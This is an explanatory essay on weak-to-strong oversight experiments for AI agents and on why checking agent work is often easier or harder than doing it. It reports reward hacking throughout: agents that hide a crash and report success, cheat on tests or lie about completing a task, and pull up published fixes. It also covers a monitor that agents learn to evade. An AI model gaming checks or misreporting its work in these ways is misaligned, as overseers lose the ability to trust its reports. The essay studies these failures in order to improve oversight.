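# The generation–verification gap in weak-to-strong experiments on AI agents

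## What does a weak-to-strong experiment test, and why must the work be hard to check?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a less capable AI model supervises a more capable one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors. Developers steer many current models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out that if a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, human raters could not reliably judge whether the code followed the user's intentions or was safe to run.

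That situation is hard to study directly, because if nobody can judge the work, nobody can tell whether the supervision succeeded. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a weak model as the overseer, since they can know things that the weak model does not.

The early experiments used single answers to single questions. Researchers now want to run them on agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. An agent's work can be very hard to produce but trivial to check. Writing a correct program may take hours, for example, while running its tests takes seconds. The difference between how well models do a task and how well they check the results is called the generation–verification gap. Researchers measure it in several ways and disagree even about its sign. When checking is that easy, a weak model can judge the work almost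 perfectly, and an experiment that relies on its judgments tests very little.

### An agent, its trajectory and two verdicts

Suppose a billing program crashes whenever a subscription renews on 29 February. An agent receives the bug report and a terminal. It searches the code, reproduces the crash, edits a function, runs the program again and reports that the crash is gone. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including every action, everything the agent observed and the final result.

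*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents with an expert's supervision, puts this in notation. The task is x. At turn t, the agent picks an action a_t based on everything so far, and the environment returns an observation o_t. The trajectory is τ = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_T, o_T). A verifier assigns it a number R(τ, x), which is 1 if the trajectory solves the task and 0 otherwise. For software, R may depend only on whether the final patch passes the relevant tests.

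A weak-to-strong experiment needs two verdicts on the agent's work. Suppose the program's maintainers wrote tests that the agent never sees, which check the renewal date in both leap years and ordinary years. Their result is R, the correct verdict (the ground truth), which the experimenter knows. The weak overseer, a less capable model, reads the trajectory and gives its own verdict, V, and the agent trains on V.

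The two can differ. For example, the agent's patch might catch the error and silently skip the renewal. The crash is gone, so the agent's closing message is literally true, but the customer is never billed again, so R is 0. A weak overseer that reads the closing message and sees the program run without errors may well answer 1. A judge's false positive rate is the share of failed attempts it accepts, where a "judge" is any language model, weak or strong, that gives a verdict.

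Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score from its grader without doing what the task was meant to require. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' figures for coding tasks with no possible solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples.

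### Sandwiching: people as the weak overseers

The idea of testing oversight with a deliberately limited overseer goes back to 2021, when Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The experimenter chooses a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. The less capable group must then get the model to perform as well as the experts would, without the experts' help. The usual example was medical advice, where people with no medical training try to get good advice from a model that was trained on far more medical text than they have read.

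Cotra also explained which tasks make poor case studies: "The more obvious the training signal is, the less a project 'counts'." The Go program AlphaGo Zero plays better than any human, and probably makes moves that top players could not recognise as good. It is still fairly easy to supervise, because winning or losing is an exact training signal and is enough to bring out the program's full strength. A coding agent is similarly easy to supervise if its overseer can run the hidden tests.

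*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experiment. In the full design, experts appear only at the end of each cycle, to grade what the non-experts achieved. In the simpler trial run, an answer key replaced the experts, and participants could consult the model only by chatting with it. The four-option multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, which asks about short stories of about 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes.

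| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either alone, beating the model by about ten points, but they fell well short of the experts. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On the MMLU questions where the participants' pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible. The trial was also easier than real oversight would be, because participants learned the correct answer after each question and could find out which ways of questioning the model worked.

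### Weak models as the overseers

Experiments with people are slow. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the people with a small model, and their setup has become the standard one. First, they train the small model on correct labels and call its accuracy the weak performance. Then they have it label new examples, some of them incorrectly, and train a large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its accuracy is the strong ceiling. The ceiling is meant to represent the best the large model could do on the task with ideal supervision.

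The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write it out as follows:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

A PGR of 1 means that the strong model did as well with weak labels as with correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor. PGR can also fall outside this range. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Lang and colleagues used a weak model with an accuracy of 64.9% and a strong model with a ceiling of 89.9%. After plain training on the weak labels, the strong model reached 65.9%, a PGR of about 0.04. With one published refinement of the training, it reached 62.2%, which is below its supervisor's accuracy and gives a PGR of −0.11.

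A strong model trained on flawed labels may still achieve a PGR above zero if it already has the relevant knowledge from its original training, because the labels then only need to indicate which task it should perform. Burns and colleagues found some support for this. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded confidence in its own predictions. In reward modelling, the task of predicting which of several chatbot replies a person preferred, the strong model usually recovered only about 10%. This is worrying for oversight, since reward modelling is the only one of their tasks in which the model evaluates somebody else's work.

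The strong model may learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including the errors. With unlimited data and plain training, it would copy the supervisor perfectly and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw part of this happen. Their strong models often agreed with the supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right, and where the gap between the models was large, accuracy against the correct answers often rose early in training and then fell. Larger models copied the errors less than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be far better at predicting human judgments than GPT-4 was at predicting a small model's. The strong models' original training data also already contained many human-level answers to tasks like these.

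They also left out the step that matters most for agents, which is training another model by reinforcement learning against the weakly supervised reward model. They only measured how accurate the reward model was.

### A PGR of 0.98 that says nothing about weak oversight

Now move this setup to the billing program and others like it. The figures are invented. A weak model, working as an agent, repairs 30% of the programs. A strong agent that trains on the ground truth repairs 80%, and this is the ceiling. The experimenter then trains the strong agent on verdicts from the weak model, which may run the hidden tests before it answers. The agent reaches 79%, so

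PGR = (79 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.98.

The weak model ran the tests and passed on the result, so V agreed with R almost every time. Training on V was therefore nearly the same as training on R, which produced the ceiling. The two runs scored 80% and 79%, and the high ratio computed from those scores reflects the similarity of the training rather than a success of weak supervision.

Two changes to the experiment would show that the weak model contributed nothing. If we replaced it with a short script that runs the tests and prints the outcome, the agent would do as well or slightly better. If the weak model could repair only 5% of the programs but could still start the tests, the PGR would rise to 74/75, or about 0.99, because the supervisor was weaker.

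This trap hardly exists in the classification tasks of Burns and colleagues, where doing the task and supplying the label are the same act. A model that gets 65% of BoolQ questions right also gets 35% of the labels wrong. For an agent, doing the task and judging an attempt at it are separate, so the 30% measures how often the weak model can repair a program but not how often it can recognise a repair.

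Suppose the experimenter removes the tests and the weak model has to judge from the trajectory alone. If the agent now reaches 45%, the PGR is 0.3. This PGR is much lower but much more informative, because the 35-point gap between the agent and its ceiling comes from verdicts that a limited overseer got wrong.

A published experiment comes close to the invented one. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, let a weak agent explore interactive tasks and trained a strong agent on its successful and failed trajectories. The strong agent could outperform one trained on expert demonstrations, which shows how much a strong model can learn from a weak one's attempts. But each trajectory was scored by the environment's own success criteria. The weak agent never judged any of them, so the result leaves open whether its judgment would have been good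 enough.

### Three requirements

The invented case went wrong because the overseer had the truth in hand. Working through the PGR formula shows what else an experiment needs.

**The strong agent can do the task, or can learn it.** Otherwise the ceiling is close to the weak performance, and the denominator of the PGR is close to zero. With a weak performance of 30% and a ceiling of 32%, a single point of noise in the agent's score moves the PGR by 0.5. An experimenter should also report the untrained agent's score, because a strong agent that repairs 60% of programs before any training starts with a PGR of 0.6 without any help from the overseer.

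**The overseer's verdicts beat chance but fall well short of the truth, and the errors are systematic.** A little algebra shows why the last clause is there. Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed. Suppose the judge accepts successes at a rate a and failures at a rate b, where b is the false positive rate. The agent's average reward is then

a·p + b·(1 − p) = b + (a − b)·p.

If a equals b, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) is 50%, no better than guessing, and the reward is the same whatever the agent does. If a is even slightly larger than b, the reward rises with p. For example, a judge that accepts 70% of true repairs and 50% of failures has a balanced accuracy of only 60%, but its reward still favors true repairs. Random errors make training slower and noisier, but the best strategy is still to repair the program.

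The result changes when b depends on the kind of failure. If the same judge accepts 90% of patches that merely hide the crash, an agent that always hides crashes gets an average reward of 0.9 per attempt, while an honest agent that always fixes them gets 0.7, so training reinforces hiding crashes. Human error tends to have a pattern too. Burns and colleagues note that a weak supervisor's mistakes depend on the example and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. An experimenter who imitates a weak overseer by flipping a random 30% of correct verdicts is therefore testing a milder version of the problem.

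**The experimenter has a source of correct answers that the overseer lacks.** This source is the hidden tests for the billing program, and the experts or the answer key in sandwiching. Burns and colleagues used correct labels for evaluation because they were running an experiment, although nobody will have such labels for work that humans cannot evaluate. These labels can also influence the methods indirectly. Stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked would have raised their PGR on reward modelling by about 5 percentage points, but they rightly did not count this as a valid method. They also checked results against the correct labels many times while developing their methods, so they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later.

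The last two requirements conflict, because whatever lets the experimenter find the truth easily will usually help the overseer too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents invent better weak-to-strong methods. They chose a weak model that was better than random but far behind the strong one, and gave the agents no access to the correct labels.

### Hard to check for whom?

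How hard a task is to check depends on the overseer and the conditions, as the trial by Bowman and colleagues shows. The QuALITY questions are within reach of any fluent reader who has half an hour, but the five-minute limit pulled accuracy down to 48.6%. Even so, one of the five participants scored 89% under that limit, and one of the five on MMLU scored 84%. Bowman and colleagues attributed these scores to unusual talent for speed-reading and for trivia, and left both people out of the results because a sandwiching experiment requires an overseer who needs the model's help. Excluding them was reasonable, but it made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help is useless.

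How hard a task is to check thus depends on the overseer, the overseer's tools and the time allowed. A model that can run the hidden tests can easily check the patch for the billing program. Checking is harder for the same model with a terminal but no tests, because it would first have to think of trying 29 February in several years. It is harder still for a model that sees only the agent's closing message. Changing any of these access rules changes the experiment, even if the tasks and models stay the same. Researchers use the term "testbed" for the combination of tasks, models, ground truth and access rules.

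Being hard to check is different from being vague. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it does not. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, since no one can write down the exact rule, but anybody can check the answer. They worry about tasks they call hard to supervise, where human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. They think much of AI safety research is hard to supervise, for instance deciding what a set of test results implies about a model's behaviour in other settings.

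### Do results on easily checked tasks carry over?

One could object that requiring hard-to-check work is too strict. Supervision on easily checked tasks might teach a model something general that also helps it on tasks nobody can check. If so, experiments with hidden tests and exact answers would be informative too.

There is decent evidence that models carry skills from easy problems to hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that training with human supervision on only the three easier levels of a set of mathematics problems can beat standard training on all five levels. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), models trained on easy data recovered 70 to 100% of the gap between an unsupervised model and one trained on hard data. The benefit may start to shrink when the jump in difficulty gets large enough, and the researchers could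 not rule out that the models had memorised some of the hard answers.

However, work that is harder to do is not always harder to check. A hard mathematics problem with a known answer is as easy to mark as an easy one. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) addresses checking more directly. It compares training on exact checks, as in mathematics and code, with training on a reward model's ratings of open-ended replies. Training on ratings improved mathematics and code almost as much as exact checks did. But when models trained on exact checks, their gains on open-ended work levelled off, whatever prompts were used. The study covered single replies and no agents, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for long trajectories, but its results don't support the objection.

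Bowkis and colleagues treat carry-over as one of two main candidates for training agents on work that people cannot supervise well, but they see a problem with measuring it. If nobody can evaluate the real task, nobody can observe whether the skill carried over, so people have to rely on a prediction that it will. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* cannot show whether skills carry over to such tasks either, because all its test questions needed reliable human labels.

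Even if the skill does carry over, the PGR of 0.98 can't be used to predict how a strong agent responds to a fallible overseer, because the overseer in that experiment made almost no mistakes. The experiment does show that the agent can learn the task, that the ceiling is about 80%, and that the training procedure works when the verdicts are good. An experimenter needs to know all of this before blaming a poor result on the overseer.

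An experiment could provide some evidence about carry-over by varying how hard the work is to check while keeping the correct answers fixed. The weak model could judge the same repairs with all of the hidden tests, then with a few, then with none. If PGR held steady as the verdicts got worse, that would be evidence that the agent makes up for its overseer's errors. A collapse in PGR would show roughly where supervision stops working. This method can only be used on work for which someone knows the right answer.

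## When is checking easier than doing, and why do agent benchmarks favour such tasks?

Repairing the billing program may take hours, but running the hidden tests on it takes seconds. Many researchers expect checking to be easier than doing in general, and computer science gives them some reason to. Roughly speaking, a problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In Sudoku, for example, filling in the grid may take many attempts, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). If they are right, checking a solution to these problems is easier than finding one.

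John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that this shows less than it seems to, because the conjecture covers only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. Wentworth's example is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print one word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

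Multiplication is a more familiar example. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but there is no known fast way to confirm on an ordinary computer, from the product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors. If the two primes are supplied as well, the check is quick. The difficulty of checking a result can therefore depend on what the maker hands over with it. An agent might hand over a closing message, a full trajectory or a set of test results.

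### Sending unclear work back

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied to Wentworth that most people's intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from everyday work and has little to do with complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less time than writing it. Auditors often catch a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it, and a buyer can recognise useful software without being able to write it. Christiano also thought that the halting example compares an easy case of doing with a hard case of checking. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can make one twelve inches tall. It would be difficult to measure a pile barely over six inches, but the customer can avoid the problem by asking for a taller one. Likewise, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that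 obviously does.

On this view, people can delegate without being able to judge every possible piece of work, as long as they recognise some good work and send back whatever is unclear. This policy lowers both acceptance rates in the reward formula. It lowers b, the share of failures that the judge accepts, but it also lowers a, because the judge turns away good work that it can't follow. The policy only works if the judge notices when work is unclear.

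Wentworth replied that an adversary would prevent this. Someone who wants to fool the checker would look for work that is wrong but seems clear, so the checker would not think to send it back. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing one carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He thought that people need a meaningful chance of catching a bad result to delegate work to AI, but not certainty.

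Wentworth and Christiano's most useful disagreement was about software security, where a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. Christiano accepted this, and proposed giving the search to another AI. The flaw is hard to find, but a person can confirm it quite easily once the second AI points to it. He had looked at some entries to a contest for innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought that laypeople could recognise the trick soon after being shown it. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the cases that contradict Christiano, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice reports a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can still prove it exists by breaking into the system.

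Another participant saw a gap in Christiano's plan. Confirming one reported flaw is easy, but the customer wants to know that no flaws remain. Even if someone fixes each flaw the AI reports until it reports no more, the customer still has to decide whether to trust that none are left.

Christiano suggests looking at cases where the truth becomes known. Weak-to-strong experiments are close to this, since the experimenter knows the right verdict. Wentworth's adversary also matters in these experiments, and it doesn't have to be malicious. An agent trained on a judge's verdicts produces more of whatever the judge accepts, including failures that look like clear successes, such as the patch that hid the crash in the billing program.

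In 2024 Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he argued that whether people can delegate work depends largely on how easy it is to check. He expects most of the goods in his house to have flaws that he would gladly pay to remove but doesn't know to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He wrote that choosing the best refrigerator for one's own long-term values is not in NP, because nobody can write down the test that a refrigerator would have to pass. One reader objected that a buyer only needs a refrigerator that is worth its price, which a quick check can often establish. The objection is fair for refrigerators, but it is less reassuring for work in which a single unnoticed flaw can do great damage.

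### Is alignment research easier to evaluate than to do?

This dispute matters in practice because several AI developers hope to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In December 2022, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave five reasons for optimism about this plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. One was that evaluation is easier than generation. He called this a very general principle and believed it applied to alignment research too.

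Two months later, Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) defended the principle with examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and people can choose a smartphone they could never build. He granted exceptions, mostly from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. For large pieces of work, he relied on AI assistance, much as Christiano did. A person who would never find a bug in a huge program can confirm it once a model identifies the line and an input that triggers the bug.

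Leike imagined extending this in levels. People can evaluate first-level tasks alone. They can evaluate second-level tasks with the help of an assistant trained only on first-level tasks, and so on. The main weakness, as he noted, is that it is hard to know which level a task is on, and so whether to trust the assistant's help.

Leike argues that if good alignment ideas were no easier to evaluate than to invent, anyone who had one would struggle to convince other people, and the field would have to wait for everybody to reach it independently. That would be strange, since researchers do learn from one another. This suggests that researchers often accept good ideas, but the plan also depends on their rejecting bad ones. The argument doesn't show that they do, because a judge with a high a can also have a high b. Leike raised the same worry in the talk, noting that training would reward an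 AI for proposals that look good to people but contain flaws they can't find.

How widely Leike's claim applies depends on the kind of research. Joe Carlsmith, in *can we safely automate alignment research*, is fairly optimistic about empirical work, because people can evaluate it much as they evaluate other science, and companies that automate science will have commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems. He is more worried about conceptual work that resembles philosophy or forecasting, where evaluation is harder and the human track record is worse. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI outputs may be more strongly correlated than the work of different people, because the models share data and training methods. If so, asking several models for a second opinion would help less than asking several people. Leike's later essay, *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), reports that the model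 Claude was by then writing almost all of the research code, but that vaguer tasks, such as applying research taste, may become the bottleneck.

Leike has also left open how much easier evaluation is than generation when the evaluator gets no feedback from the real world, for example when it is not allowed to run the code it is evaluating. Weak overseers often lack this feedback.

### Wei's five conditions

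A more practical approach is to ask which features make a task easy to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), lists five:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
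5. Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI is easier to train on a task the more of these properties the task has, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. This is a rule of thumb, but it has a basis in how reinforcement learning works. Training requires judging each of a very large number of attempts, and the AI learns faster when those judgments are quick and accurate.

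Tasks differ widely in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Wei's example of a task that is much easier to check than to do is building a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years but which, he writes, any layperson can quickly check. A layperson can see whether the pages load and the photographs appear, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, so even this task is easy to check only if the requirements for the website are defined narrowly.

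Wei's most useful point for experimenters is that preparation can make a task easier to check. Marking a competition mathematics problem is laborious, but an answer key makes it trivial. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but good test cases reduce the work to running them. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles many answers but not all. In each case, someone does hard work in advance that makes every later check easier.

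Wei also observes that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would have trouble becoming popular. The fifth condition matters less, because averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score. If he is right, well-known benchmarks are a biased sample of the work people want from AI, and an experimenter who picks one will usually get a task that someone has already made easy to check.

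### How agent benchmarks get their cheap checks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and developers use similar sets for training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a language model in eight stages, several of them on agent tasks, and shows where the easy checks come from.

The simplest kind of check uses a stored answer. In the search stage, the agent receives a question that requires several steps of research. It can make up to 100 tool calls to search the web and read pages, and must end with a short answer. A language model then compares this with an answer that Chang and colleagues already had. This judge only has to decide whether two short answers match, whereas judging the research would be difficult. The result is still somewhat noisy, since the judge gives partial credit and doesn't always grade the same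 answer the same way.

Programming tasks are usually checked with hidden tests. The agent works in an isolated computer environment, sometimes for hundreds of steps. When it finishes, the environment uploads the tests and runs them on the files the agent left behind. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

In other tasks, the agent changes a database rather than a program, and the check inspects the database's final state. In one simulated music service, the agent has to create a new playlist of a performer's biggest hits. When the agent stops, a short program checks whether the right playlist is in the database. It does not check the steps the agent took or its closing message.

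All three checks skip most of the trajectory. They work because someone specified the answer, the tests or the required state before the agent began.

Builders tend to remove tasks for which nobody can prepare such a check. Chang and colleagues dropped programming problems without tests because they give no training signal. Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) writes in *The Verification Horizon* that researchers commonly rewrite tasks to fit a particular checker, discard those that are hard to evaluate automatically, or score only some aspects of the work. The team thinks this makes the tasks agents train on systematically different from the open-ended work people give them.

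In *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a survey of training environments for agents, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most methods for adjusting the difficulty of tasks to the agent either work only on verifiable tasks or need people to step in. They note that in mathematics and programming, checking is easy and inventing good new tasks is hard. In creative writing and healthcare, anybody can propose a challenging task, but judging the result may be subjective or require an expert. Their "generator–verifier asymmetry" differs from the generation–verification gap in weak-to-strong experiments, because they use "generation" to mean inventing tasks rather than doing them.

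### From 10,000 tasks to 2,000

This selection can be strong. When Chang and colleagues taught their agent general tool use, in the stage that included the playlist task, they began with about 10,000 tasks in 1,000 simulated environments. They first discarded every task on which neither a strong teacher model nor the agent ever passed the rule-based check. They then discarded tasks that the agent already solved reliably or never solved, because an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. This left about 2,000 tasks.

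Many of the other 8,000 tasks may have been discarded because they were too easy or too difficult for the agent, rather than because they were hard to check. Chang and colleagues give only the combined effect of the two filters. The filtering also served its purpose, since the agent gained 7.8 and 9.8 percentage points on two separate tests of tool use after training on the remaining tasks.

The two filters are much better at removing checks that reject good work than checks that accept bad work. The original task collection supplemented its rules with a language model as judge, to allow for faults in the simulated environments. Chang and colleagues removed this judge and relied on the first filter instead. If a rule is too strict and rejects a good playlist because of a detail the instructions never mentioned, no model ever passes, so the first filter removes the task. But if a rule is too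 lenient and accepts an empty playlist with the right title, models pass and the first filter keeps the task. The second filter removes it only if the agent passes nearly every time. Accepting bad work does more damage in an oversight experiment, because the experimenter would count failures as successes in the ground truth.

Selection was even stricter in the search stage, which kept about 2,200 of 36,614 questions. Chang and colleagues removed roughly a quarter because the agent could answer them without searching. They then had the agent try each remaining question eight times, and kept only those it got right one, two or three times. It never succeeded on 15.5% of the questions, but eight attempts are too few to distinguish impossible questions from hard ones. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail all eight about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

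### How the Qwen team builds and validates tests

Hidden tests are the most trusted of these checks, and *The Verification Horizon* is unusually open about how they fail. The Qwen team builds its tasks from pull requests (proposed changes to shared software projects) that the project's maintainers accepted and that are linked to a description of a problem. An automated pipeline separates each change into the fix and the added tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and adds a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail.

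The pipeline then validates the script by running it twice. The script has to fail on the faulty program with the new tests added, and pass when the maintainers' fix is added as well. If either run gives the wrong result, an AI agent repairs the script. For the billing program, the tests would have to fail while renewals on 29 February still crash, and pass once the maintainers have fixed the crash.

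This precaution is sensible, but it covers only two versions of the program, and the agent will write a third. The Qwen team found tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions. One instruction consisted only of the words "do-while loop", but the tests also required another feature it never mentioned. Another instruction referred the reader to comments in a private chat channel. A third called for a fix to a module-loading problem, but its tests checked unrelated physics calculations. In a fourth case, the tests required an output message containing the original programmer's spelling mistake, so a correct program with correct spelling would fail. Such tests can pass validation because the maintainers' own version meets the unstated requirement.

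The team built a judge to find such tasks. It evaluates the task rather than an agent's attempt at it, and it can read the project, run commands and inspect the tests. Its judgements of whether an instruction was clear agreed well with human annotations, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) above 90 in every configuration. It was less accurate at recognising whether the tests matched the instruction, with scores from 75 to 81, and did best when it could also see the maintainers' fix.

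Bad tasks also distort estimates of difficulty. The team found that low-quality tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks a model never solved than of those it solved often. An experimenter who looks for difficult tasks by selecting those with the lowest success rates will therefore collect many broken ones. Filtering out the low-quality tasks before training improved results on two of three programming benchmarks and left the third about the same.

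### When passing the tests is not enough

A test script inspects only the finished program, so it can't distinguish an agent that worked out a repair from one that passed improperly. The Qwen team reviewed trajectories for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the published fix, interfering with the tests, or tailoring the program to visible test cases. The team had already blocked some obvious routes, for instance by deleting later changes from the project's history. After that, trajectories with most kinds of suspicious behaviour passed less often than average. The most important exception was retrieving a ready-made solution, which occurred in only 4.3% of trajectories, but 72.3% of those passed the tests, compared with 60.0% overall.

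The team therefore added a monitor during reinforcement learning. It checks each trajectory's commands, network use and edits for patterns that suggest a shortcut, and lowers the reward when it finds such a pattern. After each interval of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of new trajectories and adds any new patterns to the monitor's list. The table gives the averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. The first row is the sum of the other two.

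| Share of attempts (%) | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.79 | 61.09 |
| Passed, but the monitor flagged the attempt | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed, and the monitor did not flag it | 40.22 | 60.53 |

Flagged successes fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while unflagged successes rose by about 20 percentage points. An experimenter who looked only at the test results, in the first row, would have preferred the agent trained without the monitor, although more than two fifths of its successes were flagged. Late in that agent's training, its test score could stay high while its unflagged successes fell sharply.

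The 0.56% figure is uncertain, however, because it counts only successes that the monitor flagged as hacked, and the agent had trained to avoid being flagged by that same monitor. An exploit that the monitor missed would count as a clean success. The monitor could also wrongly flag an attempt in which the agent did the repair itself. The regular updates reduce the risk of missed exploits, and the large rise in unflagged successes makes it likely that much of the improvement is real. A separate review by people who hadn't designed the monitor would have been stronger evidence.

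### The experimenter's check and the overseer's check

Wei's conditions apply to someone who has the tests or the answer key. In a weak-to-strong experiment, only the experimenter should have these. An agent's work on a benchmark can therefore be easy to score with the scoring script but hard for an overseer to check without it.

An experiment by the Qwen team shows how hard judging can be without a test script. It used 104 tasks in which an agent writes a complete software project from a description. Each original project came with tests that served as an approximate ground truth, but the evaluator, another AI agent, didn't have them. It turned the description into a checklist, inspected the project, ran it, and gave it an overall score. For each task, it scored up to four attempts by different models, which the team had chosen to differ widely in quality.

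Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of four evaluators, giving its highest score to the attempt with the best test result in 70.4% of tasks. Even the weakest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did so in 54.5% of tasks, compared with about 25% for a random choice. But the team points out that picking the best of four very different attempts is the simplest task for an evaluator. Deciding whether a single attempt was good enough went less well. The projects that Claude Opus 4.7 rated as passing overall had an average score of only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests.

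The evaluators' mistakes were systematic. With the early instructions, an evaluator would often read the code without running it and accept work that looked plausible. When it did write tests, they covered individual functions, so a project that couldn't even start might still get a good score. Sometimes it repaired the agent's code before grading it, or excused a failed test. Better instructions raised one evaluator's success rate at picking the best attempt from 57.9% to 67.4% over four versions, but a fifth version with even more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

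The verdicts were still useful for training. A model trained on about 9,100 attempts that an evaluator had approved scored 23.5 on a programming benchmark, compared with 21.6 after training on the same number of randomly chosen attempts. Training for longer on all 19,050 attempts gave 24.8. So filtering with an error-prone evaluator improved the score when the amount of data was the same, but in this case training on roughly twice as much unfiltered data improved it slightly more.

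This arrangement is close to what a weak-to-strong experiment needs, but these evaluators were strong models, and a deliberately weak one would probably do worse. The arrangement would stop working if the overseer could download the original project and run its tests.

### Has checking become the harder part?

*The Verification Horizon* claims that, for coding agents, producing a complicated solution is no longer difficult and checking it reliably has become the harder problem. The paper gives two reasons. First, people can't fully state what they want, and often discover a requirement only when they see it violated. Second, an agent trained on an imperfect check learns to exploit the difference between the check and what people wanted, so the difference grows. The paper concludes that no fixed check will stay reliable and that developers must keep improving their checks as agents improve.

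The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result. It implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Christiano's reply to Wentworth applies here too, since a customer can insist on a program whose behaviour is easy to establish. The theorem therefore adds little support for the claim, which depends on the paper's experiments.

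Besides tests and evaluators that build their own tests, the team tried two other kinds of check. For web pages, a judge scored screenshots and source code against a checklist. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of tasks evidently hid many errors. Models trained on such judges' scores learned to raise them by writing longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this problem.

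The other check was the reaction of real users, who know best what they wanted. Their messages gave little information, since 76.6% of the reactions after the opening request were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, and a language model had to interpret them. Even so, a model trained to avoid the steps users had rejected scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for one trained simply to imitate the same records.

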